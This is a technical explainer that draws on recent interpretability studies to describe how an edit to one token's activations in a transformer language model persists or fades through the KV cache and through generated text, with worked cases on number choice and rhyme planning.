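# How an edit to one token's activations persists or fades as a language model generates text

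## What an edit to one token can change later on

A large language model generates text one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It represents each token as lists of numbers, one for each stage of processing, and whoever runs the model can overwrite those numbers as it runs. Researchers do this to learn what the numbers are for, and developers do it to control the model, usually by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the output toward some behaviour, such as shorter answers. The numbers can also change by accident, when a stray particle flips a bit in a chip.

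Steering usually adds a vector to the model's activations at every token it generates. A *single-position edit* changes the activations at only one token, and the model then generates hundreds or thousands more tokens without further edits. The effect may fade within a few words or determine the whole answer, depending on how the model carries information from one token to the next.

### How a transformer generates text

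Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-4B, a small open model). A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the *residual stream*. The value of that sum for one token at one layer is the token's *activation* there. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, a layer makes two additions to the activation h of the token at position i:

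h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Information moves between tokens only through attention, and each token receives it only from earlier ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation into the model's predicted probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies every token's activation by three learned matrices and so obtains a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update the token at position t, it takes the dot product of t's query with the key of each token up to t. These scores become weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

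αₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d)

oₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key. So a token's key determines how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what the token contributes.

A token's activations never change once the model has computed them, because no token takes in information from later ones. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives the *KV cache* from this property. The model can store the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer instead of recomputing them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) sets out the two phases of generation in a few lines of code. In the first phase, the *prefill*, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, fills the cache and produces the first new token. It then repeats a loop in which it processes only the newest token. At each layer, it compares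 that token's query with the stored keys and adds the token's own key and value to the cache. After the last layer, it picks the next token.

Only the cache and the latest token pass from one generation step to the next, so an edit must change at least one of them to affect later steps.

### Where the edit goes

Editing the activation of the token at position *p* as it leaves layer *l* changes the keys and values for *p* from layer *l*+1 to the top, as well as the prediction made at *p*, because these are all computed from the edited activation. The keys and values for *p* at layers up to *l* are already in the cache and don't change, and neither does anything stored for earlier positions.

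If the next token is the same in the edited and unedited runs, its activations are also the same through layer *l*. At layer *l*+1, its query is compared with the altered key of *p*, and the altered value enters its weighted average of values. Its output from that layer therefore changes, and so do its own keys and values from layer *l*+2 upward. The token after that can pick up the change from both *p* and this token. With each step, the cache holds more altered entries, even though the edit is no longer applied.

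Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, checked the first part of this on saved caches. They changed a single number in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B, at the last token before the model's answer. This could change only the keys and values in layers 30 to 35 at that position, and they confirmed from the stored tensors that lower layers and earlier positions were unchanged. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports a similar boundary at the following token, where the carried effect of an edit at the output of layer 43 turns sharply toward the altered digit between layers 44 and 45. An edit low in the stack therefore alters nearly every layer's stored entries for *p*, while one at the output of the last layer leaves nothing in the cache and can act only through the token the model picks next.

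The entries that later tokens store can matter more than those of *p* itself. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a prompt with a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a status field, then changed the field from pending to shipped. Refreshing only the field's own keys and values had almost no effect. On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is a full switch to the new one, Llama-3.1-8B reached −0.028. Recomputing everything after the field gave 1.0, and transplanting the entries at eight of the later positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 across the three models in that test. The later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks, had already stored the conclusion that followed from the field, and the models used that stored conclusion to decide.

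Li changed a word in the prompt that had plenty of text after it, whereas an edit at the last prompt token has no tokens after it until the model generates them. Li's results also include an exception, in which refreshing the field alone was enough when the model wrote out its reasoning before deciding. This means the reasoning tokens read the field directly. Tokens can read an edited position directly or get its information second-hand from other tokens, and an experiment that swaps only the entries at *p* will miss the second-hand effect.

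The change also passes from lower to higher layers within each later token. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) distinguishes differences caused by a layer's own cache from those caused by an incoming activation that lower layers have already altered. The incoming activation contributes more at all three layers examined. In four selected cases where a mismatched cache had made the model's answer wrong, restoring the caches of layers 36 to 42 corrected one answer, while replacing those layers' attention outputs corrected all four. Restoring only the upper layers' caches can fail because the lower layers' caches still alter the activations that reach the upper layers.

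The effects described so far travel by the *cache route*, in which later tokens read altered keys and values. In the *text route*, the edit changes a word that the model generates. The new word enters the context as input to the first layer, so it alters every layer, including those that the edit itself could not reach. If someone deletes the cache and has the model reread the transcript, the altered keys and values are gone but the changed word remains. Zhu and Zhu describe both routes for deliberate edits, and Huang and colleagues trace hardware errors along the text route, up through the layers to a corrupted token that the model then takes as input. An edit can also change the stored keys and values directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) does this once, before generation begins.

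Some models have layers that don't keep a separate entry for each token. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, notes that the Qwen3.5 models alternate ordinary attention with linear attention, which combines the tokens into one running state of fixed size. In the linear-attention layers, an edit to one token can affect later tokens through this state. *WriteSAE* (2026) edits such states directly and finds that these edits also change the output.

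### How much of the edit a later token takes in

The attention formula gives the size of the effect at layer *l*+1 exactly, so long as the text is the same in both runs. Write α for the weight that a later token t puts on *p*, and suppose first that the edit changes only the value of *p*, from v to v + δ. Every other term in the sum stays put, so

change in oₜ = α(v + δ) − αv = αδ

The later token receives the change multiplied by the attention weight. If the edit also raises the score of *p* by some amount ε, by way of its key, the weight itself moves to

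α′ = α·exp(ε) / (1 − α + α·exp(ε))

and the output changes by α′δ + (α′ − α)(v − u), where u is the weighted average of all the other tokens' values. With a weight of 0.02, a score increase of 1 lifts it to about 0.053. For small weights, α′ is close to α·exp(ε), so both terms are still roughly proportional to α. Further up the stack the sum is less tidy, because there the later token's query and its neighbours' entries have shifted too.

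If a head puts a weight of 0.02 on *p* and an edit moves *p*'s value vector by 10 units, the head's output moves by 0.2. Suppose the context then becomes ten times longer, *p* keeps its score, and the added tokens score much like the old ones. The numerator of the weight stays the same and the denominator grows about tenfold, so the weight drops to about 0.002 and the output moves by about 0.02. By this estimate, the effect of a single edit on the head's output is inversely proportional to the length of the text.

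Real attention is less regular. Even with fixed scores, the weight on *p* falls proportionally much less in a head that concentrates on it. A weight of 0.9 means odds of nine to one, and a context ten times longer reduces these to 0.9 to one, which still leaves a weight of 0.47. The scores also change, because each new token has its own query. The model therefore recomputes at every position what to take from an earlier token, which is central to Jumle's account of what attention can do that a stored vector cannot. The weight on *p* may be negligible for five hundred tokens and then jump when the text returns to a subject that *p* is relevant to.

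As long as attention scores stay within a fixed range, softmax weights must eventually shrink like 1/n in a context of n tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a token can keep its weight only if its lead in score grows with the logarithm of n. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues measured the loss in a small model trained to find one relevant document among many. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 among 500 documents to 0.74 among 1,000, 0.19 among 2,500 and 0.01 among 10,000. But even among 2,500 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right one first for 51% of the queries.

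The model's design matters as much as the length of the context. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on contexts of about 8,000 tokens and tracked the entropy of their attention, a measure of how widely it spreads. If a context grew eightfold and every attention weight split eight ways, entropy would rise by ln 8, or about 2.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The average shift was 2.6 nats in a model with ordinary full attention and 0.2 nats in one that picks a limited number of text chunks for each query. In the second kind of model, an edited token's later influence depends less on slow dilution than on whether the model picks the chunk that contains it.

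### From a shifted probability to a changed word

A diluted edit can still change the text, because the model picks one token at each step. A small shift in probability usually leaves that pick unchanged. But a long answer has many steps, and if the shift changes even one word, the edit can affect the rest of the answer through that word, because the model generates each later token from the text so far.

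If the leftover influence has a 0.1% chance at each step of producing the first changed word, the chance of no changed words in 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 63%. It passes one half after 693 steps and reaches 95% after 3,000. Answers of that length are ordinary for models that reason in writing. On a set of 400 mathematics problems, Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, counted about 5,500 tokens per answer from an unedited Qwen3-1.7B.

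A constant chance per step is a simplification. Words change mostly at near ties, where two candidates have almost the same probability. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) finds that edits made at such points changed which token was most likely in 2.8 to 10.7% of cases, and that the model was usually confident again one position later. Those edits were made at the near ties themselves, so the figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a distant edit, but they show how unevenly the risk is spread across steps. The total chance of a change depends mainly on the sum of the chances at each step. Twenty near ties at 5% each, with no risk anywhere else, give a 64% chance of at least one change, almost the same as a thousand steps at 0.1% each.

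An edit is less likely to change a later word if its influence weakens as the text grows. If the chance per token again starts at 0.1% but halves every 100 tokens, the chances add up to only about 0.145, and the probability that a word ever changes is about 13%, however long the answer runs. If no word has changed by the time the edit's influence through the cache has died away, the two runs go on producing the same text.

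An edit's influence *fades* if the difference between the edited and unedited runs shrinks toward zero over later tokens. It *lasts* if the difference levels off and stays there for as far as anyone has measured, and it *builds up* if the difference grows. Which term applies can depend on which difference is measured. For example, an edit can change one word in the first sentence but stop affecting later predictions when both runs are given the same text. Its influence through the cache has then faded, but its influence through the text may last to the end. A changed word also doesn't guarantee a changed answer, since the new word may be a synonym and the two texts may continue with the same content.

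### Telling the two routes apart

In ordinary use the routes act together. To separate them, an experimenter combines two caches with two texts:

| | Text from the unedited run | Text from the edited run |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean cache** | Neither route (baseline) | Text route alone |
| **Edited cache** | Cache route alone | Both routes |

The experimenter fills the lower right cell by making the edit, letting the model generate text and keeping its cache. The cell above it uses the same text, passed through the model again from the start without the edit so that the cache is clean. The lower left cell uses text from an unedited run, passed through the model with the edit applied. The experimenter then asks the model the same question in all four conditions and compares the answers. If the effects of the text and the cache add, switching from a clean to an edited cache changes the answers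 by the same amount in both columns. If the amounts differ, the effect of the cache depends on the text.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran experiments that together cover all four cells. A model wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, six for each. During the turns about one place, Berg and Kaiser added a steering vector built from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. They then switched it off, asked the model to choose a place, and measured the log-probability of the steered place minus that of the other.

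In OLMo-2-32B, the model with the fullest reported results, text written under positive steering shifted the model's choice toward the place described, even when the model re-read the text without steering. Keeping the original cache shifted the choice further in the same direction. When the model wrote all its passages without steering and the steering vector was added only as it re-read them, the choice shifted by a similar amount. The cache effect was robust in five of the seven models tested. Estimates of this effect from steered and neutral text differed detectably in three models, by 11 to 16%, so the effects of the text and the cache are close to additive. With negative steering during re-reading, the two effects could oppose each other, and the model could turn away from the place its own text praised.

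Berg and Kaiser steered whole turns of many tokens, six times over, and found larger effects with more repetitions. Their result shows that steering can affect later output through the cache, and that this effect can outweigh that of the words, but it doesn't measure the effect of editing one token. The same is true of *Latent Introspection* (2026), which fills the lower left cell with a different method. The experimenters fixed the model's first reply in advance, injected a vector across the middle layers while the cache for that exchange was forming, removed the vector, and asked the model whether anything had happened to it. The visible text was the same with or without the injection, so any effect on the answer had to come through the cache.

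The *fixed-text re-run* is the most direct way to track an edit's influence over distance. It passes one finished text through the model twice, with and without the edit, and compares the predictions at every token. Vitenko did this with 789 long answers, 1.93 million tokens in all, comparing the probability of each token in the two runs. Because the text is the same in both runs, the edit can affect predictions at later tokens only through the cache. The comparison therefore gives a curve of influence against distance that is unaffected by differences in wording. If the text comes from an unedited run in which the model always took its most likely token, the first place where the edited run prefers another token is exactly where the two runs would have diverged if each had generated its own text.

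Averaging the change in token probabilities over a long text can hide an edit's effect. The average can be close to zero even when the edit has shifted the probabilities at the few places that decide the text's course, because most tokens in a finished text are nearly certain and their probabilities hardly change. Suppose one candidate has probability 0.999 and its only rival has 0.001. The *margin*, the gap in log-probability between the two leading candidates, is then 6.9 nats. An edit that reduces the margin by 0.3 nats lowers the favourite's probability only to 0.9987, so the ratio of the new probability to the old is almost 1. The same reduction would change the word where the margin was only 0.2 nats.

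In *free generation*, the model chooses its own tokens after the edit. This measures what a user would get, but both routes are active, so the result cannot by itself show which one caused a change. Two runs that sample tokens at random will also differ without any edit. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues always take the most likely token, while Jumle lets the model sample but uses the same random numbers in every condition.

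An edit can change a model's output without steering it. In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, edits along the chosen direction corrected 93 problems the model had got wrong and spoiled 64 it had got right. Edits in random directions corrected 224 and spoiled 234, so they changed many outcomes with almost no net effect. To show that an edit controls free generation, an experiment therefore needs to compare it with a random edit of the same size.

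## An edit to one neuron that changes the second digit of an answer

Qwen3-4B usually answers 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30. Every integer in that range is equally correct, so an edit that changes the answer changes the model's preference without affecting correctness. Huang and Liu used this request to follow a change in one neuron's value through the model. Their edit changes the answer from 17 to 15. Both runs write the same first digit, so the edit affects the second digit only through the stored context.

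### The neuron and the edit

The MLP in each layer computes thousands of intermediate values, called neurons. A neuron with value z adds z·v to the residual stream, where v is a fixed vector from the model's weights. Raising the neuron's value by δ therefore adds a small steering vector, δ·v, to the token's activation.

Huang and Liu searched the last quarter of the layers for neurons that affect the choice of number. They chose neuron 8172 in layer 29 (layers are numbered from 0 to 35) from twenty candidates because removing it raised the probability of 17 the most when the range was 1 to 40. Setting it to zero raised the share of sampled replies equal to 17 from 2% to 77% across sixteen new wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 40. They also found such a neuron in two related Qwen models, but not in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B.

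The main experiment used a much smaller edit and the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." At the last token before the number, Huang and Liu added 1.82 to the neuron's value of −9.86. Across the eighteen prompts they tried, an addition of this size was typically about 5% of the length of the MLP's output. They switched the edit off before the model processed any part of the number. With 87.5% of the addition, the model still answered 17, and with the full addition it answered 15. Edits of matching size to another neuron in the same layer left the answer at 17 at every strength they tried.

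### Why the shared first digit isolates the cache

Qwen3-4B writes 17 as two tokens, a 1 and then a 7. The edit acts on the token before the 1, and both runs produce 1 as the first digit. When the model generates the second digit, the edit is off and the text so far is the same in both runs. Only the cached entries for the edited position in layers 30 to 35 differ, so any difference in the second digit must come through the cache.

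After the 1, the unedited model favours 7 over 5 by a margin of 0.390 nats, or odds of about 1.48 to 1. The edit lowers the margin by 0.420 nats to −0.030, which favours 5 by odds of 1.03 to 1.

The edit also changed the log-odds for the first digit, and by more than for the second. It lowered the log-odds of an answer in the twenties against one in the teens by 0.609 nats. But answers in the twenties had a probability of about three in ten million before the edit, so this had almost no effect on the probability that the first digit would be 1.

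Huang and Liu also made two far larger edits that did change the first digit, from 1 to 2. One was in layer 35, the last layer, where it could change the choice of digit but nothing in the cache, and the model then wrote 24. The other was in layer 28, so it also changed the cached entries of the seven layers above, and the model wrote 27. With a second wording, the two edits gave 23 and 27, respectively. In each pair, the text before the second digit is the same, so the difference in that digit comes from the cache. Only two of the four wordings they tried met their conditions for this comparison, and the layer-28 edit was more than twice as long as the whole MLP output it was added to.

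### Which stored entries carry the effect

To find out which part of the cache matters, Huang and Liu saved the caches from the edited and unedited runs and swapped entries between them, only at the edited position. They then fed in the first digit, 1, which was the same in both runs, and let the model finish the number.

| Cache when the model reads the 1 | Margin, 7 versus 5 (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
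| Unedited | +0.390 | 17 |
| Unedited, with edited entries in layers 32–33 | +0.104 | 17 |
| Unedited, with edited entries in layers 30–35 | −0.030 | 15 |
| Edited | −0.030 | 15 |
| Edited, with clean entries in layers 32–33 | +0.257 | 17 |
| Edited, with clean entries in layers 30–35 | +0.390 | 17 |

Exchanging all six layers reproduced the other run exactly. The transformer architecture guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the exchange was done properly. Exchanging entries at the preceding token, which the edit cannot reach, made no difference.

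Exchanging only layers 32 and 33 produced about 68% of the full effect in either direction, and the pairs of layers below and above them account for some of the rest. Within layers 32 and 33, exchanging only the values moved the margin by about 54% of the full effect, and exchanging only the keys moved it by about 14%. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the edited token contributes when a later token attends to it, and less from a change in how much weight it gets. The two contributions are not fully separate, because changing either the keys or the values in layer 32 also changes the queries in layer 33.

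The answers alone would be misleading here, because the two runs start at different distances from a tie. Putting clean entries into the edited cache restored 17 for every pair of layers tested, but no pair of edited entries was enough to produce 15 in the unedited cache. The edited run is only 0.030 nats from a tie, so undoing 7% of the edit's effect brings back 17. Producing 15 in the unedited run takes 93% of the effect, since that run is 0.390 nats from the tie.

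### From the cache to the second digit

At the token 1, attention heads read the altered entries. To find out how much each of the 32 heads in layer 33 contributes, Huang and Liu put clean values for layers 32 and 33 into the edited cache and recorded the outputs of layer 33's heads. They then copied some of these outputs into the ordinary edited run.

Replacing the output of head 26 alone moved the margin from −0.030 to +0.123 and restored the answer 17. This shift was 82% of the shift from replacing all 32 heads, and 36% of the edit's whole effect. Replacing the other 31 heads together also restored 17, but it moved the margin only to +0.004, so head 26 had about 4.5 times their combined effect on the margin. Huang and Liu also tried head 0, which had almost no effect, but it is a weak control because its output had changed only 4.4% as much as that of head 26.

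The larger effect of head 26 does not come from a larger change in what the layer writes. The two replacements changed the attention output of layer 33 by nearly the same length (1.739 and 1.733), and their direct contributions to the margin were also nearly equal (0.022 and 0.023 nats). The difference arises above layer 33. While the model processed the 1, Huang and Liu held the MLP outputs of layers 34 and 35 at the values they had in the edited run without any head replaced:

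| | Effect of head 26 (nats) | Effect of the other 31 heads (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later MLPs free to respond | 0.153 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
| Later MLPs held fixed | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.0025 |

Holding the later MLPs fixed almost eliminates the gap between the effect of head 26 and that of the other heads. Those MLPs had amplified the change from head 26 about fivefold and barely altered the net effect of the change from the other heads. Even a single MLP can strengthen one change and weaken the other. In calculations from the saved activations, holding only the layer 34 MLP fixed cut the effect of head 26 from 0.153 to 0.088 nats and raised that of the other heads from 0.034 to 0.062 nats.

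The attention formula alone isn't enough to predict what an edit does to the next word, because two equally large changes can have effects that differ several times over. The gap also shrank in a second prompt, from 0.045 to −0.010 nats, and in a third, from 0.147 to 0.010 nats. In both prompts, the answer stayed at 17 whatever Huang and Liu replaced.

### When the influence persists and the answer stays the same

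Huang and Liu chose their prompt because an edit changed its answer. They had edited two neurons, and two others as controls, across eighteen wordings of the request. Only one of the 199 conditions they measured changed the most probable answer, and all the detailed experiments start from that condition. Before any edit, the prompt was 0.390 nats from a tie between 17 and 15. The next closest prompt was 3.031 nats from a tie, and the median across the eighteen prompts was 19.775 nats.

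The edit moved the balance from 17 toward 15 in all eighteen prompts, by 0.284 nats on average. Even the prompt second-closest to changing its answer would need a shift more than ten times that average.

A prompt that played no part in the selection shows the same thing in more detail. Huang and Liu asked the model to "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive" and raised the dose by 5%:

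| Prompt | Margin before | Shift | Margin after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected near a tie | +0.390 | −0.420 | −0.030 | 17 becomes 15 |
| Held-out wording, 5% higher dose | +10.931 | −0.360 | +10.571 | 17 stays 17 |

The shifts were similar, and head 26 again moved the margin in the expected direction, by about 0.10 nats. But the odds of 7 against 5 only fell from about 56,000:1 to about 39,000:1, a change that readers could not detect from the output, even over thousands of sampled replies.

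The edit's influence can persist without changing the answer, because a shift of this size changes the answer only when the top candidates are nearly tied. Someone who counted only changed answers would conclude that the edit worked in the first prompt and that its effect vanished in the second, although the cache carried a similar shift in both.

Looking only at the most likely token can also overstate an edit's effect. In the selected prompt, a model that always takes its most likely token switches from 17 to 15. But among the thirty possible answers, the edit lowered the probability of 17 only from 60% to 49% and raised that of 15 from 40% to 51%, so a user who samples replies would get a different number only about one time in ten.

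Huang and Liu later tried twelve new wordings, with the neuron, the head and the dose fixed in advance. They tested a wording further only if the model answered 17 without the edit, and only one qualified. Of the others, five gave 15, three gave other numbers, and three reached the 80-token limit without a choice. In the wording that qualified, the edit lowered the margin from 5.853 to 5.437 nats, and the answer stayed 17.

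The control is also weak because it consists of a single neuron. Editing that neuron moved the balance between 17 and 15 in the opposite direction in all eighteen prompts, by 0.074 nats on average. The layer-29 neuron clearly has a larger effect than the control neuron, but one comparison can't show how unusual that is among thousands of neurons.

Changing the neuron's value can change the model's choice, but that doesn't mean the neuron is the usual cause of that choice. When the model had already given a number earlier in the conversation, that number influenced its next one. Huang and Liu tried to reproduce this influence by copying the neuron's value from one history to another, on a scale where 1 is a complete match to the other history's probabilities. The score was 0.0007 in Qwen3-4B. In a related test with the first digit fixed, they instead copied the earlier number's stored keys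 and values across all layers, and got scores of 0.75 and 0.90. The two tests differ in their prompts and in what they score, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the stored keys and values normally carry much of an earlier number's influence on a later one, and that this neuron carries very little.

The detailed measurements cover only the first token after the edited position, or at most the few tokens that finish the answer. They show that an edit can act through the cache to change which word the model generates, but not how its influence changes over the next hundred tokens.

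### What the layers above do with an edit

The edit to layer 29 had only six layers above it. Researchers often add steering vectors at much lower layers, and every later layer responds to them. This matters for persistence because if those layers turn an edit into a state that the model maintains by its own computation, the effect no longer depends on the original vector.

Because each layer adds its output F(h) to the activation h, a small edit δ leaves the layer as approximately

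δ + Jδ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. The first term is the edit itself and the second is the layer's response, which may reinforce the edit, cancel part of it or point in a new direction. *Chaos in reason* (2026) attributes the survival of perturbations to the first term, which carries them forward even though normalisation limits the input to each block.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, separated the two terms. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B prompts with ten worked examples of a word task, such as turning verbs into the past tense, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. A steering vector built from correctly ordered prompts, added at the last prompt token, could bring the right behaviour back. They then added the vector v at its usual layer and subtracted the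 same v at a higher one. If r stands for everything the layers in between wrote in response, the subtraction leaves

(h + v + r) − v = h + r

If r were already a working representation of the task, the behaviour should survive.

In all fourteen cases, seven for each model, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and blocks 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Before that depth, the layers' response to the vector was not enough to sustain the effect without the vector itself. By then, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer, so the late survival is poor evidence of a state specific to the task.

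But subtraction may make the layers' response look weaker than it is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to cancel part of what the layer just below it added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions is about −0.2, so if both are equally long, the upper one removes a fifth of the lower one. The correction also grows with the size of the contribution below. If the layers have already cancelled a fifth of v when the experimenter subtracts all of v, the remainder includes −0.2v, which pushes away from the task and could hide a weak but real state.

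Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such corrections help explain why steering takes very large vectors. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports that later layers partly repair the effect of a single early perturbation. Shih and colleagues' vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between a shuffled and a correct prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural length, they had almost no effect. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt once, at one layer, also had almost no effect, because the other tokens still held the shuffled prompt's entries and the higher layers kept reading them.

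The subtraction also leaves the cache partly edited. Between the two layers, the model computes the token's keys and values from activations that still contain v, and later tokens can attend to them. Shih and colleagues scored only a short answer directly after the edited token, so their result doesn't show how those entries would affect a longer text. An edit can influence later tokens through the cache even if it never becomes self-sustaining within its own token.

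Another approach is to track how an edit changes as it passes through higher layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning. Vectors at many layers gave similar gains, which could mean that an early vector turns into the vector that training would have found for a later layer. To test this, they measured the shift that each vector caused at every higher layer and compared its direction with that of the vector trained for that layer.

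In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the edit made at layer 14 does not turn into the edit trained for a later layer. The shift from the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the trained vector of layer 15, 0.23 with that of layer 17 and 0.11 with that of layer 20. At layer 25 the similarity was 0.05, which means the two were nearly perpendicular. For two random directions in a space of this size, it would typically be within about 0.02 of zero.

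The shift stays partly consistent across tokens. For a vector added at the first layer, the similarity between the shift at an individual token and the average shift was 0.96 one layer up, fell to 0.31 at layer 25, and rose to 0.57 at the last layer. At the output, the average shifts produced by vectors added at any layer below the last had similarities of at least 0.75 to one another. Vectors added at different depths thus have a similar effect on the choice of words, though they reach it by different paths through the model.

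Two perpendicular vectors might have the same effect, in which case the angles would mean little. To test this, Sinii and colleagues trained further vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the originals, and these performed worse. Their results rule out one simple form of self-sustaining state, a copy of the later layer's own steering vector, but the edit could still have become some other state. They also added their vectors at every token, so the shift at any one token combines the effect of its own edit with effects carried over from earlier tokens.

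The layer at which an edit is made also affects how it can influence later tokens. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector to the tokens of one sentence out of ten and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence it was. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Beyond layer 8, it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the number of layers left to process the signal before the network damps it. Huang and Liu's edit worked from layer 29, but it only had to change the choice between two digits that were already candidates, whereas naming the right sentence takes further computation after the signal has been read.

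Some edits change a state that the model then uses. Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which each move changes a state with eight possible values, and the model writes down the state after every move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They edited the layer 12 activation of the token that records this bit so that it represented the opposite value, while the printed token stayed the same. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind had this result in about 2% of cases. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a value for the model to compute with rather than a fixed answer. The same edit did not have this effect in models that had not learned to write out the intermediate states.

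Shih and colleagues also let the model write its own sequence of states, kept the runs that were correct up to the edited token, and made the edit once. In the second version of the puzzle, the model followed the edited value in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states, and its final answer agreed with the edit in 85%. The effect was weaker in the first version, where the final answer agreed with the edit in 72% of cases. Only the first state after the edit shows the effect of the cache alone, because once the model has written that state, the text can also carry the edit forward.

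## An edit at a line break that changes the rhyme word

Huang and Liu's edit changed the second token after it. Rhyming couplets allow a test over a longer distance because the rhyme is completed at the end of the second line. In the couplets that models completed for *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. An edit at the line break can change that word through the cache or through the words in between. An edit that only makes the model more likely to output some word would affect the start of the second line instead.

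### The "rabbit" couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see what the model represented at each token, they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any token. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The sound of "it" at the end of the first line had activated them.

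Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. They applied this edit to one token at a time and measured the probability of a different last word. The edit worked only at the line break. Because the rest of the second line stayed the same in this test, the edit could affect the line's last word only through the cache.

They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break and let the model rewrite the whole line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the new line ended in that word 70% of the time. The earlier words in the line changed too. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, the unedited model wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" feature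 also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing that feature led to a different construction that ends in "habit".

The 70% may include lines that don't end in the target word, since one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". It also measures how often the model follows an inserted target word, not how often it plans one of its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their features miss some plans, or the model doesn't always make one.

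### Whether the words or the cache carry the rhyme

Once the model has written "the path of a lone white", "rabbit" is a likely next word even without the edit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, measured how much these earlier words contribute to the choice of rhyme word in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for that line's rhyme sound and added strongly amplified features for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of lines. Without an edit, the 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

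Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from lines written with and without the edit and had the model supply it again with the edit on and off, which amounts to the four-way test of text and cache. With the edit on, the model chose the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines. With the edit off, it chose the original rhyme in nearly 60% of the lines written under the edit and nearly 100% of the lines written without it. Most of the effect therefore came through the cache. The altered words did little to make the new rhyme more likely, though they may have made the original one less likely. But the figure of nearly 100% is inflated, because Hanna and Ameisen had selected couplets that the model rhymed correctly.

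Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a larger role for the words in the second line that come before the rhyme. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by adding a vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. The vector was the average difference in activation between first lines with two different rhymes. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. With ordinary lines, every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. With lines written under steering, the models produced the target rhyme about as often.

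These results are compatible. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so its rhyme competes with any rhyme the new words suggest. The altered words do hint at a rhyme, but they influence the model much less when it can still read the first line.

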